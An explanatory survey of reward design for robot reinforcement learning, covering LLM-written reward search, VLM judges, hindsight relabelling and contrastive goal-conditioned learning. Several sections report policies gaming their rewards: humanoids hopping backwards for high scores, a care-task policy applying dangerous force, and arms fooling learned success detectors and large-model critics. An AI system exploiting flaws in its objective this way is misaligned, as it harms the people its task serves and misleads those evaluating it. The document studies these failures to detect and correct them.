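Published results for these systems are hard to compare because each system uses its own language model, learning algorithm and tasks. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduces a benchmark, BIRD, that rebuilds 14 methods from shared parts, so researchers can change one part at a time. The paper compares six of the methods, with Claude Opus 5 writing all the reward functions. Each search trained 40 policies, except with one method, where it trained four.

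REvolve, a supervised method that keeps a population of good candidates instead of only the best one, did best on three of the four groups of tasks, and RDA did better on the fourth. None of the other methods consistently outperformed the rest.

The researchers also tested 30 design choices by switching them on one at a time. Four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of the policy that earned the most under its own reward function during training
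- summarising the feedback
- ranking candidates by task success
- giving the language model the previous four turns as context

The other 26, including tips on reward engineering and access to the environment's source code, showed no clear benefit.

The researchers then tried 24 variations on RDA, using four of the robot-arm tasks, and arrived at a recipe called ERA-U, which ranks candidates by VLM ratings. ERA-S is identical except that it ranks them by the reference reward or success flag. In an overall ranking on all 21 tasks, ERA-S came first and ERA-U second, and the order stayed the same without the four tasks used for tuning. VLM ratings can therefore replace the benchmark's score fairly well, but with some loss in performance.

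For four of the methods, the researchers also calculated how far each round's best reward function was from the human-written reference reward, using a distance that ignores differences due to shaping. On the robot-arm tasks, this distance rose slightly over five rounds and had almost no correlation with how well the policies performed. The search found functions that trained good policies without recovering the reference reward. A generated reward function is therefore mainly a training aid, and the score or judge that ranks the candidates defines the objective.

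### High scores for hopping backwards

If the ranking score is the real objective, its flaws carry over to the policies. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers rated 257 clips of trained policies for completion (whether the robot did the task) and naturalness (whether it did the task in the way they expected). The clips included 67 policies for HumanoidBench's walking and crawling tasks. Nine of these policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, but the robots flailed, and the raters judged all nine unnatural.

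The researchers also wrote two policies by hand, in case training had just happened to find strange ones. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned a comparable reference reward. The reference reward for walking multiplies scores for upright posture, speed close to 1 m/s and low effort, and a robot can satisfy all three by hopping.

A more worrying case came from Assistax, a set of simulated care tasks. A policy trained to scratch a patient's itch did well on the reference reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kN of force, about the weight of 300 kg and enough to cause severe pain. The policy scored poorly on a separate Assistax reward that represents the patient's preferences.

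Only two people rated the behaviour, and both were authors of the study. They agreed less on naturalness (rank correlation 0.54) than on completion (0.83). But on the humanoid tasks, 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible, and few people would describe backward hopping as walking. The study is good evidence that the reference rewards are faulty, but weaker evidence of how often the methods produce unnatural behaviour elsewhere.

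### What a video leaves out

A VLM judge might detect the hopping, but it would probably miss the force. A tool resting on a rigid simulated arm looks much the same whether it presses with 3 newtons or 3,000. Speed is also hard to estimate, since it depends on both the distance covered between frames and the time between them. The VLM judge in BIRD received 20 evenly spaced frames from each episode. Episodes in Assistax and HumanoidBench last 1,000 steps, so the frames are about 50 steps apart, and no frame would show a brief blow that falls between two of them.

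People who watched the clips had similar trouble. Their completion ratings correlated with the benchmark score at 0.78 on the robot-arm tasks, but at only 0.36 on Assistax and 0.26 on HumanoidBench. On Assistax, raters often couldn't tell whether the tool was touching its target, and their average rating was 0.45, compared with an average benchmark score of 0.24. Claude Opus 5 rated poor policies about as accurately as people did, but on high-scoring policies its ratings were off by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for people. An unsupervised search therefore gets less reliable guidance as its policies improve.

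VLMs also make mistakes about things that are visible. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) tested four of them on 200 robot recordings from each of three policies, asking why each attempt had succeeded or failed. The best model averaged 52% accuracy, and no model scored above 63% on any policy's recordings. The models often reported that the gripper had touched an object when it had touched nothing, and Gemini 3.1 made this mistake more than half the time.

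One remedy is to give the judge measurements from the simulator. RDA's assessment of the package task cited logged values for hand contact, and ERA-U's judge receives data on the robot's state. But this helps only if someone includes the right quantity, such as contact force, and the judge may still weigh the data badly.

*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) is a system that uses video feedback to revise reward code. Sadikoglu and colleagues had three vision-language models (VLMs) rate robots using videos from three angles and facts from the simulator. The VLMs rated one competing method's trotting robot 3.94 out of 5, although its measured score was 0%. That score multiplies survival, speed, foot coordination and smoothness, so a complete failure on any one of them makes it zero. Sadikoglu and colleagues conclude that VLM ratings alone can't establish that a robot's legs are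 moving correctly. They also ran human comparisons on three tasks, in which people preferred ROOT's policies to those of other methods 51% to 63% of the time.

### Finding the weights by asking questions

People can also compare outcomes described in numbers, which lets them consider force as easily as anything visible. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) uses such comparisons to turn a task description into a weighted sum. The procedure is meant for non-experts and guides them through the design instead of handing the job to a language model.

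The person begins by listing objectives and asking why each one matters. For a car journey, avoiding traffic and construction both matter because they save time, so "minimise time" replaces them. The person then chooses a measurement for each remaining objective, such as trip length in seconds, and draws a diagram of which measurements cause which to remove redundant ones. A measurement can be left out if the reward function already accounts for all its causes, and an algorithm finds the cheapest set that meets this condition.

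The last step sets the weights, w₁ to wₙ, for the measurements x₁ to xₙ. Suppose x₁ is minutes saved and x₂ is dollars saved. If the person would pay $10 to save 20 minutes, then 20w₁ ≥ 10w₂, so a minute is worth at least 50 cents. If they wouldn't pay $20 for the same saving, a minute is worth at most a dollar. The next question might set the price at $15, halfway between the two. With more measurements, the possible weights form a many-dimensional region. Each answer rules out part of that region, and the method chooses questions that will rule out a large part whatever the answer. The number of questions grows as n log κ, where κ rises with n and with the precision required.

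Shi and Knox prove their results but report no experiments, and some of their assumptions look fragile. The method assumes that every answer is correct. If the person makes a mistake, the method permanently rules out the true weights. Later questions concern only the remaining weights, so no answer can contradict the earlier ones and reveal the error.

Dropping redundant measurements can also conflict with using a weighted sum. Trip time is redundant if distance and average speed are known, but it equals distance divided by speed, which no weighted sum of the two can reproduce. The person would have to notice this and add the ratio as a separate measurement.

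### What people still supply

Someone still has to describe the task, and the wording matters. Lee and colleagues wrote the instructions for their humanoid tasks themselves because the benchmark had none. Throwing the package was wrong only because those instructions asked the robot to maintain contact. Someone also has to build a simulator that exposes the relevant quantities and can train dozens of policies with a reasonable amount of compute. On HumanoidBench, each search in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* took about 24 hours of GPU time.

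The search also needs a measure of success. For a supervised method, a person has to write a score or a success test. With a VLM judge, nobody has to write one, but people have to check whether the judge's input shows the outcome. In BIRD, the VLM rated clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome, and people found the problem only when they looked at the clips and rendered them again.

Finally, people have to judge how the agent does the task, which a goal state doesn't specify either. Ma and colleagues tried this with a simulated humanoid learning to run. After each round, a person described in words what was wrong with the gait, replacing the automatic feedback. Twenty other people then compared the resulting policy with the best one from the automatic search. A large majority preferred the policy trained with human comments, which ran a little slower but had a safer and more stable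 gait.

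## Goal-conditioned policies and learning from missed goals

If a language model writes the reward function, it still has to write a new one for each task. A goal-conditioned policy needs only a new goal, because the same reward rule applies to every task. The reward is 1 if the current state passes the success test for the goal g, and 0 otherwise.

This reward is sparse, and hindsight relabelling makes it usable by treating the outcome of a missed attempt as if it had been the goal. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the standard version, HER, with the example of a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. The shot would have gone in if the net had been further to the right, and the player can learn from that.

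### How a failed attempt becomes a successful one

HER needs two pieces of code from the designer. The success test f_g(s) returns 1 if state s satisfies goal g and 0 if it doesn't. The map m(s) returns a goal that state s satisfies. If goals are puck positions, m(s) just reads off where the puck is. Training then repeats these steps:

1. Pick a starting state and a goal g, and run the policy towards g.
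2. Store each step of the episode in a memory called the replay buffer, along with g and the reward.
3. Take a state that the agent reached later in the episode, such as the final one, and use m to turn it into a new goal g′.
4. Store a second copy of the steps with g′ in place of g, and recompute the rewards using the success test for g′.
5. Update the network on a random sample of steps from the buffer.

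Suppose the arm has to push a puck to within 2 cm of the 30 cm mark. It pushes three times, and the puck ends up at 12 cm.

| Push | Puck stops at | Reward if the goal is 30 cm | Reward if the goal is 12 cm |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 4 cm | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 cm | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 12 cm | 0 | 1 |

The original copy gives the agent no reason to prefer one push to another. In the relabelled copy, the third push earns a reward of 1, so when the puck is at 9 cm and the goal is 12 cm, training moves the estimated value of that push towards 1. With γ = 0.9, the estimate for the second push moves towards 0.9 and the estimate for the first towards 0.81. The same network handles every goal, so training on the 12 cm goal also affects how the agent pushes when the goal is 20 or 30 cm. As the pushes get longer, the relabelled goals get farther away too.

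Relabelling works because the goal influences which actions the agent chooses but not what those actions do to the puck. It requires an off-policy learning algorithm, such as Q-learning, which can learn from actions chosen for some other purpose. Kaelbling's 1993 algorithm relied on the same fact to update every goal after every step, but that takes a lot of computation when there are many goals, and HER uses only a handful per step. Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, returned to updating every goal, using a network that outputs values for all goals together. With 512 goals, it trained only 34% more slowly than a network that updated one goal per step, and 264 times faster than one that relabelled each step with every goal in turn.

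### The original experiments

Andrychowicz and colleagues first tried HER on a row of n bits. Each action flips one bit, and the agent has to turn a random starting row into a random target row. This never takes more than n flips, but 50 bits can form about 10¹⁵ rows, so an agent exploring at random has practically no chance of hitting the target. DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, solved the task for up to 13 bits on its own and up to 50 with HER.

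The next experiments used a simulated robot arm, which had to push a box to a point on a table, hit a puck so that it slid to a target out of reach, and lift a box to a point in the air. DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, solved none of these tasks on its own. Adding a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states helped a little with sliding. With HER, DDPG solved all three almost perfectly. It also learned faster with HER when only one goal mattered, and faster still when it practised on many goals instead of that one.

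Relabelling each step with four or eight replacement goals, taken from states later in the same episode, gave the best results, and only this method solved the sliding task almost perfectly. Replacement goals drawn from all of training worked worst. Using more than eight per step also reduced performance, because too few stored steps then kept their original goal.

The researchers also replaced the binary reward with several formulas based on the box's distance from the target, or on how much that distance had changed. None of these shaped rewards solved any task, with or without HER. In some runs the arm learned not to touch the box, because clumsy early pushes often moved it the wrong way and earned a penalty. The comparison is limited because the formulas were simple and replaced the success reward, whereas potential-based shaping adds to it. Andrychowicz and colleagues accept that a good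 shaped reward exists for every task, but point out that finding it takes a lot of knowledge about the task.

On a physical arm, the lifting policy succeeded in two of five trials. It had trained with exact box positions, while the real system had to estimate them from a camera. After the researchers retrained it with about 1 cm of random error in its observations, it succeeded in all five. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017), Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues used HER and a binary reward to train a puck-pushing policy that worked about as well on a real arm as in simulation. To make the policy transfer, they randomly varied 95 properties of the simulator, including the puck's friction and the height of the table. Specifying a goal doesn't remove the work of choosing those properties and their ranges, which somebody had to do.

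### Random outcomes and lucky runs

HER can badly misjudge an action whose result depends on chance. Suppose a table has ten marked spots, and a hard strike sends the puck to one of them at random. The agent makes 100 hard strikes, aiming ten at each spot. On average, one of the ten strikes aimed at the 30 cm spot lands there, so the success rate in the original records is 10%, which is correct.

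But about ten of the 100 strikes land on that spot, regardless of the intended goal, and HER relabels each one as a success at reaching 30 cm. If it stores four relabelled copies of each, the buffer holds 41 successes and nine failures for that goal, a success rate of 82%. An agent that learns from this data has little incentive to learn a more careful push.

Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2018) had already listed an unbiased version of HER as an open research problem in *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*, which released a set of robot tasks with binary rewards. In *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, Blier and Ollivier (2021) showed how bad the bias can get by adding an action to an environment that sends the agent to a random state and freezes it there. They proved that HER overestimates the value of this action for every goal, and in their experiment the agent learned to choose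 it every time.

They also proved that HER has no such bias in a deterministic environment where the agent can reach every goal from every start. This helps explain why HER does so well on simulated robots. Their unbiased algorithm avoids relabelling but gives noisier estimates, and it learns less efficiently than HER when the environment is deterministic.

Schramm, Granados and colleagues (2022), in *USHER*, keep the relabelling and correct for what they call survivorship bias. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s and ends up in s′. By Bayes' rule, the relabelled data for goal g over-represents that outcome by a factor of

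P(reaching g later | s′) / P(reaching g later | s, a)

The chance of the puck reaching the 30 cm spot is one in ten before the hard strike and 100% once it is there, so the factor is 10 and each relabelled success should count a tenth as much. Weights can't account for failures missing from the relabelled data, so USHER also trains on goals drawn at random, regardless of what the agent reached. The network estimates the probabilities itself.

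In one simulation, HER learned to run a red light, while USHER learned to wait for it to change. In another, a robot threw a ball at a target with a 50% chance of wind, and USHER succeeded 75% of the time compared with HER's 55%. On a physical wheeled robot, USHER succeeded on six of ten goals and HER on four, a difference that could easily be chance. USHER matched HER on deterministic arm tasks but needed about 2.5 times as many network evaluations per update, and plain HER still performed well when noise was slight. A designer therefore has to recognise when a task needs USHER's correction.

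### Which parts of a state count

In the 2017 arm tasks, the map m kept the object's position and discarded everything else, including its rotation and the angles of the arm's joints. Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2026), in *Goal Sets, Not Goal States*, measured how much a choice like this affects success rates. They trained agents on recorded robot data using five algorithms. When a goal was a complete state, the agents succeeded on 24.5% of attempts at manipulation tasks such as moving cubes. When goals contained only the variables used in the benchmark's success test, they succeeded on 60.6%. In a simple maze, where little of the state was irrelevant, the choice made almost no difference (47.2% and 47.6%).

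Their own method lets the user make this choice after training. Each goal comes with a query, a row of ones and zeros that marks which variables count, and the success test ignores the rest. Training uses many queries, most of them unrelated to the final task. This raised success on the manipulation tasks to 55.0%, and the same network could aim for either a cube position or a gripper position. It still had trouble matching a cube's full pose. A person has to name the variables that matter, but this is far less work than writing a reward function, and changing the list doesn't require retraining. The method assumes that the state is a list of meaningful variables, which a camera image doesn't provide.

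More abstract goals cause a different difficulty, because there is no single goal for m to return. Many different states count as "the dishes are clean", and each of them also satisfies countless other goals. Matthews and colleagues faced this problem in Craftax, a survival game that generates a new world for each episode. They defined 512 goals, such as collecting a piece of wood or standing next to a certain creature, each with a condition that the program can check. Many of the conditions follow a pattern, such as holding a given number of some item, but people still had to decide which goals to include.

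If goals are sentences, a VLM can serve as the map. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that is supposed to put a green container in a bowl but puts in a roll of tape instead. A VLM watches the video and writes an instruction that the robot satisfied, "put the tape in the bowl". It then scores each attempt in a group as 0, 0.5 or 1 against that instruction. The paper's baseline algorithm, GRPO, learns by comparing attempts within a group, so it cannot learn from a group in which every attempt failed. Relabelling lets it learn from many of these groups.

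In simulation, the method matched GRPO's final performance with about a fifth as many attempts. On a real arm, it raised success from 0% to 56% in 160 attempts, while GRPO reached 22%. To be reliable, the VLM needed a list of the objects in the scene and the options to answer that the robot had done nothing meaningful or that the outcome was unclear. Removing any of these reduced the gains.

Relabelling an instruction also creates a mismatch, because the robot chose its actions while following a different one. The exact correction multiplies the probability ratios for every step so far. In these long episodes, the typical product was about two trillionths, far too small to learn from. Xu and colleagues correct only for the current step, which introduces a small bias.

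### Tolerances and practice goals

The success test also needs a tolerance. Andrychowicz and colleagues used 7 cm for pushing and lifting and 20 cm for sliding. Their box was 5 cm wide, so at 7 cm it could count as delivered with its nearest side still 4.5 cm from the target point. A 20 cm tolerance would be a serious mistake for the arm that has to put a block in a bin, because a block resting against the outside of the bin, 10 cm from the centre of its floor, would pass the test, much as it could score well under the distance reward.

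A tighter tolerance makes success rarer. Blier and Ollivier show that, when outcomes are noisy, the chance of landing within a distance ε of a goal shrinks in proportion to εⁿ, where n is the number of dimensions in the goal. Halving the tolerance therefore makes success eight times rarer for a three-dimensional position and 64 times rarer for a six-dimensional goal. Without relabelling, their goal-conditioned agent stopped learning at six dimensions. HER avoids this shortage of successes because the agent reached each relabelled goal exactly. A designer can therefore set the tolerance to suit the task instead of the abilities of an untrained agent.

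The timing of the success test also matters. If the test checks only position and the episode ends at the first success, a puck that slides over the target without stopping counts as having reached it. Andrychowicz and colleagues checked the object's position at the end of the episode, which rules out most such cases.

They also chose where to place the practice goals. Pushing goals came from a 30 cm square on the table, while lifting goals were 10 to 45 cm in the air. At first the arm couldn't learn to lift. The researchers got it to work by recording one state in which the gripper already held the box and starting half the episodes there. They later found that this was unnecessary if some of the goals were on the table. A good choice of practice goals can therefore partly replace reward shaping, and automatic curricula are designed to make that choice without a person.

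### Success tests learned from images

A robot with only a camera can't directly read a mug's position, so its designer has to build a tracking system or find another way to recognise success. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier, a network that estimates the probability that an image shows the finished task, and used the logarithm of that probability as the reward. A person supplied 80 images of success for each of three tasks: pushing a mug onto a coaster, draping a cloth over a box, and putting a book into any free slot on a shelf. The classifier could accept the book in any of the free slots, whereas a single goal image would have specified only one.

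Training the classifier first and then training the policy on its output gave a success rate of 0% on all three tasks. *End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* (Singh, 2019) describes a robot that was meant to push an object onto a marker. It moved its arm in a peculiar way instead, and the classifier gave a success probability of 1.0 even though the task was not done. A classifier learns to separate the images in its training set, and its output for unfamiliar images may be badly wrong. Reinforcement learning searches for behavior that produces a high output, so it tends to find these errors. To prevent this in advance, a person would have to supply examples of every kind of failure the robot might produce.

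Singh and colleagues avoided this by updating the classifier while the robot learned. Their system, VICE-RAQ, treats images from the robot's own attempts as examples of failure, so a strange pose that scores well soon becomes a counterexample. At regular intervals, the user also labels one image as showing the task complete or incomplete. The system picks the image with the highest predicted probability of success since the last label, because a false positive there would do the most damage. The user labeled 25 images for the mug, 50 for the cloth and 75 for the book, and each task took 90 minutes to four hours of robot time.

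The final policies succeeded in all ten trials of each task. Without the questions, the success rates were 0% for the mug, 100% for the cloth and 60% for the book, so the human answers were essential for at least one task. A person provided only 105 to 155 labelled images per task, but each set defines one task, so another task would need new images.

### Large models as success tests

Newer models, trained on recordings from many robots, can score a robot's success from a video and a written instruction, so nobody has to collect images for each task. Policies can still exploit these models. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using scores from one such model, Robometer. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of attempts in which the arm failed and opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9. When they trained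 the arm on the simulator's measure of task completion instead, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.6, a change within the margin of error.

Before training, Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time, barely better than chance, when the failure was opening the wrong drawer. Most failed attempts achieve little and get low scores, but opening the wrong drawer looks like progress. Aimless failures therefore gave way to both successes and wrong-drawer failures, and the success rate alone would have suggested that training was going well. Used as a yes-or-no test of success, Robometer accepted 89% of wrong-drawer failures and only 73% of real successes.

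The problem also occurred on a physical arm, where the wrong-drawer rate was 8.3% before training, 24.2% after training on Robometer and 10.0% after training on true completion. Luo and colleagues found a fix that needs no human labels. They redraw each video with every object not named in the instruction back in its original place, and score it again. This removed nearly all of the extra wrong-drawer failures, but it requires a way to redraw the scene and addresses only one type of mistake.

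General-purpose models have similar weaknesses. *SOLE-R1* (2026) tested models such as GPT-5 and Gemini as reward sources and found that they failed mainly through reward hacking, in which policies raised the predicted progress without completing the task. Published accuracy figures may not reveal these weaknesses. *FailBench* (2026), which compares 13 failure detectors on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 sources, notes that a single benchmark usually covers one robot, one family of tasks and one definition of failure. A detector can also score well on staged failures by recognising signs of the staging.

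### Goals without task-specific choices

*Environment Agnostic Goal-Conditioning, A Study of Reward-Free Autonomous Learning* (Åström, Topp and Malec, 2025) tries to avoid most of these choices. Its software turns an ordinary reinforcement learning environment into a goal-conditioned one. Any observation can be a goal, and the success test is an exact match in grid worlds or a limit on normalised distance in continuous environments. The agent never sees the environment's reward. It picks its own goals, learns with HER, and afterwards pursues whichever observation the user asks for.

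In Cliff Walking, a small grid where stepping off a cliff sends the agent back to the start, the goal-conditioned agent found the best route sooner than a standard DQN agent trained on the real reward. It also learned to reach 38 of the 48 squares, the maximum because the other ten are cliff. Frozen Lake is harder because the agent moves in its chosen direction only a third of the time. There, with two of the three ways of picking goals, the goal-conditioned agent did about as well as the standard agent but took two to three times as long, and neither matched the best possible policy. In a version of Mountain Car, where a car has to build up momentum to climb the steeper of two hills, the goal-conditioned agent reached the top only intermittently, and the standard agent reached it in two of eight runs.

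Average success across all goals rose fairly steadily, but success on any particular goal could rise and then collapse. This happened even in Mountain Car, which is deterministic, so the network may have been forgetting old goals as it learned new ones. On Frozen Lake, the bias towards lucky runs could also contribute, because the ice is slippery and the agent used HER without a correction. Åström and colleagues do not settle the cause. A user who cares about one goal would have to test the agent on that goal, and would probably want to save a copy of the network while it still worked.

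Mountain Car also shows that a generic goal space can misstate the task. The car only has to pass a certain point on the hill, at any speed. But an observation includes both position and velocity, so the goal has to specify a speed as well, and the success test rejects many valid ways of reaching the top. Åström and colleagues plan to allow ranges as goals. Someone would then have to specify that the velocity range includes every speed, which is the same kind of knowledge that Vélez García and colleagues' queries supply.

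### Human inputs that remain

Even when a robot has reliable sensors, a person still decides which variables can form a goal, how close the robot must get to it, when to test for success and which goals the robot practices. These choices can serve many tasks in the same environment, so each new task needs only a goal. If the robot has to judge success from images, someone must also supply examples and answer questions, or check that a ready-made model doesn't classify the wrong outcome as success. The designer has to know whether chance affects outcomes enough to require a correction to HER. Someone also has to design the observations, actions and simulator.

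## Learning to reach goals with no reward signal

An agent trained with HER still gets its reward from a success test. Contrastive reinforcement learning, which Benjamin Eysenbach and three colleagues introduced in 2022, uses neither a reward nor a success test in training. The agent learns which states tend to follow from which actions, then chooses actions that are likely to lead to the goal. A person specifies the goal but doesn't have to write a rule for scoring progress towards it.

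### Telling real futures from random ones

The method uses two encoders, neural networks that each turn their input into a list of numbers. One encoder, φ(s,a), takes a state and an action, and the other, ψ(g), takes a state that could serve as a goal. Both lists have the same length. Multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results gives a score, φ(s,a)·ψ(g). Training repeats these steps:

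1. Run the policy towards a goal and store the episode in the replay buffer.
2. Pick a stored state s and the action a that the agent took there.
3. Jump ahead a random number of steps in the same episode and use the state there as the positive example. With γ = 0.9, the jump averages ten steps.
4. Use the later states that belong to other samples in the batch as negative examples.
5. Adjust both encoders so that the positive scores higher than the negatives.
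6. Adjust the policy so that it chooses actions with a high score φ(s,a)·ψ(g).

Using a later state as the positive example is a form of hindsight relabelling. Step 5 uses the InfoNCE loss:

loss = −log [ e^(positive score) / (e^(positive score) + sum of e^(negative score)) ]

Suppose there is one positive with a score of 2 and one negative with a score of 0. Then e² is about 7.39 and e⁰ is 1, so the fraction is 7.39/8.39, or 0.88. The encoders in effect assign the real future a probability of 88%, and the loss is −log 0.88, or about 0.13. Equal scores would give a loss of 0.69, and swapping the two scores would give 2.13. With 255 negatives at 0, a positive at 2 gets a probability of only 2.8%, so adding negatives makes the encoders learn finer distinctions.

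After enough training, the score approaches

φ(s,a)·ψ(g) = log [ P(g | s,a) / P(g) ]

P(g | s,a) is the probability that the agent will be at g at a later moment chosen at random, with nearer moments more likely to be chosen. P(g) is the base rate, meaning how often g turns up as a later state across the whole buffer. The score is the natural log of P(g | s,a) divided by P(g), so a score of 2 means the action makes the goal about 7.4 times as likely as its base rate, and a score of 0 means the action makes no difference.

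Suppose the arm has to put a block in a bin, and the block is in the bin in 1% of all later states. The arm is holding the block above the bin. If opening the gripper raises the probability to 50%, that action scores log(50%/1%), or about 3.9. If moving away gives 2%, it scores log(2%/1%), or about 0.7. Both probabilities are divided by the same 1% base rate, so the action with the higher score is also more likely to lead to the goal.

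In continuous spaces, the formula compares probability densities, so the agent can learn without ever matching a goal exactly. Training needs no tolerance for deciding when a goal counts as reached. But the loss only compares different goals for the same state and action, so adding 5 to every score for one action would leave the loss unchanged while making the policy favor that action more. *A Single Goal is All You Need* (Liu, Tang and Eysenbach, 2024) includes a small penalty that stops the scores from drifting this way.

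### Training on one hard goal

The 2022 version had the agent pursue goals of varying difficulty, which a person had to provide. Liu and colleagues' only change was to give the agent the same goal in every attempt, the single hard one that the user cares about. They had expected this to work badly because an agent that has never reached a goal has no good estimate of how to reach it. The encoders and the policy still train on many goals, since any later state in the buffer can serve as one.

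In three of the four tasks, a simulated robot arm had to put a lid on a box, move a block to another bin or insert a peg into a hole. The fourth was a spiral maze. Random actions never completed any of them.

| Task | Random attempts, all failures | Attempts until the trained agent's first success |
|---|---:|---:|
| Lid on box | 600,000 | 3,197 |
| Block in bin | 600,000 | 9,329 |
| Peg in hole | 600,000 | 15,895 |
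| Spiral maze | 400,000 | 11,724 |

The figures for the trained agent are averages over five training runs. Before its first success, the arm learned to move its hand, then to push the object, and then to pick it up. On all four tasks, training on the single goal gave a higher success rate than training on a range of easy, medium and hard goals that a person had designed.

The method also beat SAC, a standard reward-based algorithm, even when SAC had a dense reward. On the arm tasks, this was the benchmark's own reward function. SAC's reward rose during training, but the agent rarely reached the goal. SAC with HER and a sparse reward did no better. Other researchers have solved these tasks with dense rewards, so the comparison shows only that SAC made poor use of the dense reward functions here, not that they were useless.

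Training the policy on only the hard goal lowered performance, so the method's success doesn't come from specialising in that goal. Replacing the two encoders with one network that takes the state, action and goal together also made exploration much less effective. When Liu and colleagues gave the agent an impossible goal in a maze, it appeared to head for the goal and got stuck, leaving much of the maze unexplored. They could not explain why the method explores so well when the goal is reachable.

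Later results suggest that aiming only at the final goal is less reliable on some tasks. In *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues (2026) trained agents on nine simulated tasks. Ordinary contrastive reinforcement learning succeeded in 46% of attempts on its best task, and never on a task where a humanoid had to get around a wall. Their method gives the policy the direction and distance to the goal in the space that ψ has learned. On one pushing task, this raised the success rate from 4% to 55%.

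They tried this method with the agent aiming either straight for the final goal or for promising states it had already visited. When it aimed for the final goal, 38 of 45 training runs reached it. On two tasks where the agent rarely reached the goal early in training, most runs failed. All 45 runs reached the goal when the agent aimed for visited states, though this lowered the success rate on some easier tasks. The algorithm picks these states itself, so the added reliability requires no human effort.

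### A reward that nobody wrote

Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, offer an explanation for the exploration. They start by assuming that training makes φ(s,a) equal to the average of ψ over the states that follow. The score then becomes

φ(s,a)·ψ(g) = average of ψ(future state)·ψ(g)

Nearer future states get more weight in this average, just as nearer rewards do in a discounted return. Up to a constant factor, the score is therefore the return of an agent that receives a reward of ψ(s)·ψ(g) in each state s. This reward measures how similar the state's representation is to the goal's. The policy behaves as though it were rewarded for visiting states that resemble the goal, even when the encoders' estimate of how to reach the goal is poor.

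At the start of training, the encoder gives nearly all states the same representation, so everything resembles the goal. Training reduces this similarity, which would be useless if it persisted. The contrastive loss falls when the encoder separates states from one another, and a component that all states share doesn't help separate them. Since every representation has a fixed length of 1, the encoder has to shrink the shared component to make room for the differences.

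Suppose the goal's representation is (1, 0), and two states the agent often visits have representations (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). Both have a similarity of 0.8 to the goal. The encoder can separate the two representations further by moving them to (0, 1) and (0, −1), which reduces their similarity to the goal to 0. States the agent hasn't visited keep their high similarity, so the agent heads for them next. Bastankhah and colleagues prove that similarity falls to zero in this way under simplifying assumptions, including that the goal's representation stays fixed while the agent explores a region that doesn't contain the goal.

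The process reverses when the agent finds the goal. The goal becomes a positive example for the states that led to it, which pulls their representations towards the goal's and leaves a trail of high similarity from the start to the goal. The agent then follows this trail instead of exploring. The researchers observed this part in their experiments but have not proved it.

One experiment used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs. To rule out effects specific to neural networks, the researchers stored each state's representation, a list of numbers, in a table. Before the agent solved the puzzle, the states it visited most had the representations least similar to the goal's, and afterwards they had the most similar. When the table instead held a separate similarity value for each pair of states, the agent needed about 100 times as much experience. The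 shared representations therefore seem to matter more than the neural networks.

The researchers also changed the representations directly. In a maze of four rooms, they gave one patch of floor the same representation as the goal and kept it fixed. The agent was strongly drawn to the patch and often detoured through it even when it reached the real goal. Giving a whole room the opposite representation made the agent avoid that room, which might be a way to make exploration safer.

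Contrastive reinforcement learning therefore still has a reward in effect, but the reward is learned rather than written by a person. This removes the need to design a formula, but it also leaves no formula to check before training. To find out what attracts the agent, an engineer has to compute the similarities for many states and see which are high. The learned reward also has an advantage over the fixed image classifier that Singh and colleagues' robot exploited. If a state is mistakenly given a high similarity to the goal, that similarity should fall as the agent repeatedly visits the state without reaching the goal. VICE-RAQ relied on a comparable correction but also needed a person to label some images. Here the correction is automatic, but Bastankhah and colleagues offer no guarantee of how quickly it works, and in the worst case the agent might have to search every state.

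### Deeper networks and longer tasks

Most reinforcement learning uses networks with only two to five layers. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, trained contrastive agents with up to 64 layers on ten simulated tasks, and up to 1,024 on the hardest. To keep training stable, they used shortcut connections that carry information past groups of layers, along with other standard techniques. They measured how many of an episode's 1,000 steps the agent spent near its goal. Compared with four-layer networks, deeper ones increased this number by a factor of two to five on robot-arm tasks, more than 20 in long mazes and more than 50 on tasks with a humanoid.

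The largest relative gains are partly due to low starting scores. An agent that improves more than fiftyfold when the maximum score is 1,000 must have started below 20. But the deeper networks also did better than other goal-conditioned methods on eight of the ten tasks. On the other two, both humanoid mazes, SAC learned faster at first, but the deep contrastive agent eventually caught up.

Performance often jumped at a particular depth instead of rising steadily. The jump came at eight layers in one maze and at 64 in a task where a humanoid had to get past a wall. Some of the deepest networks did this with odd movements, such as vaulting over the wall. In a maze where the agent had to move away from the goal before it could approach it, the four-layer network gave high scores to places a short straight-line distance from the goal, even with a wall in between. This is the same error as rewarding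 the arm for holding a block against the outside of a bin. The 64-layer network's scores followed the path around the wall. Extra layers can therefore help a network learn routes that a designer would otherwise have to build into a dense reward.

Depth didn't help every algorithm. SAC with HER gained nothing beyond four layers, and contrastive agents that learned only from recorded data improved little. Wang and colleagues also trained deep and shallow networks on the same experience. The deep network did much better when another deep network had collected the experience, but no better when a shallow one had. Depth seems to help agents both find useful experience and learn from it.

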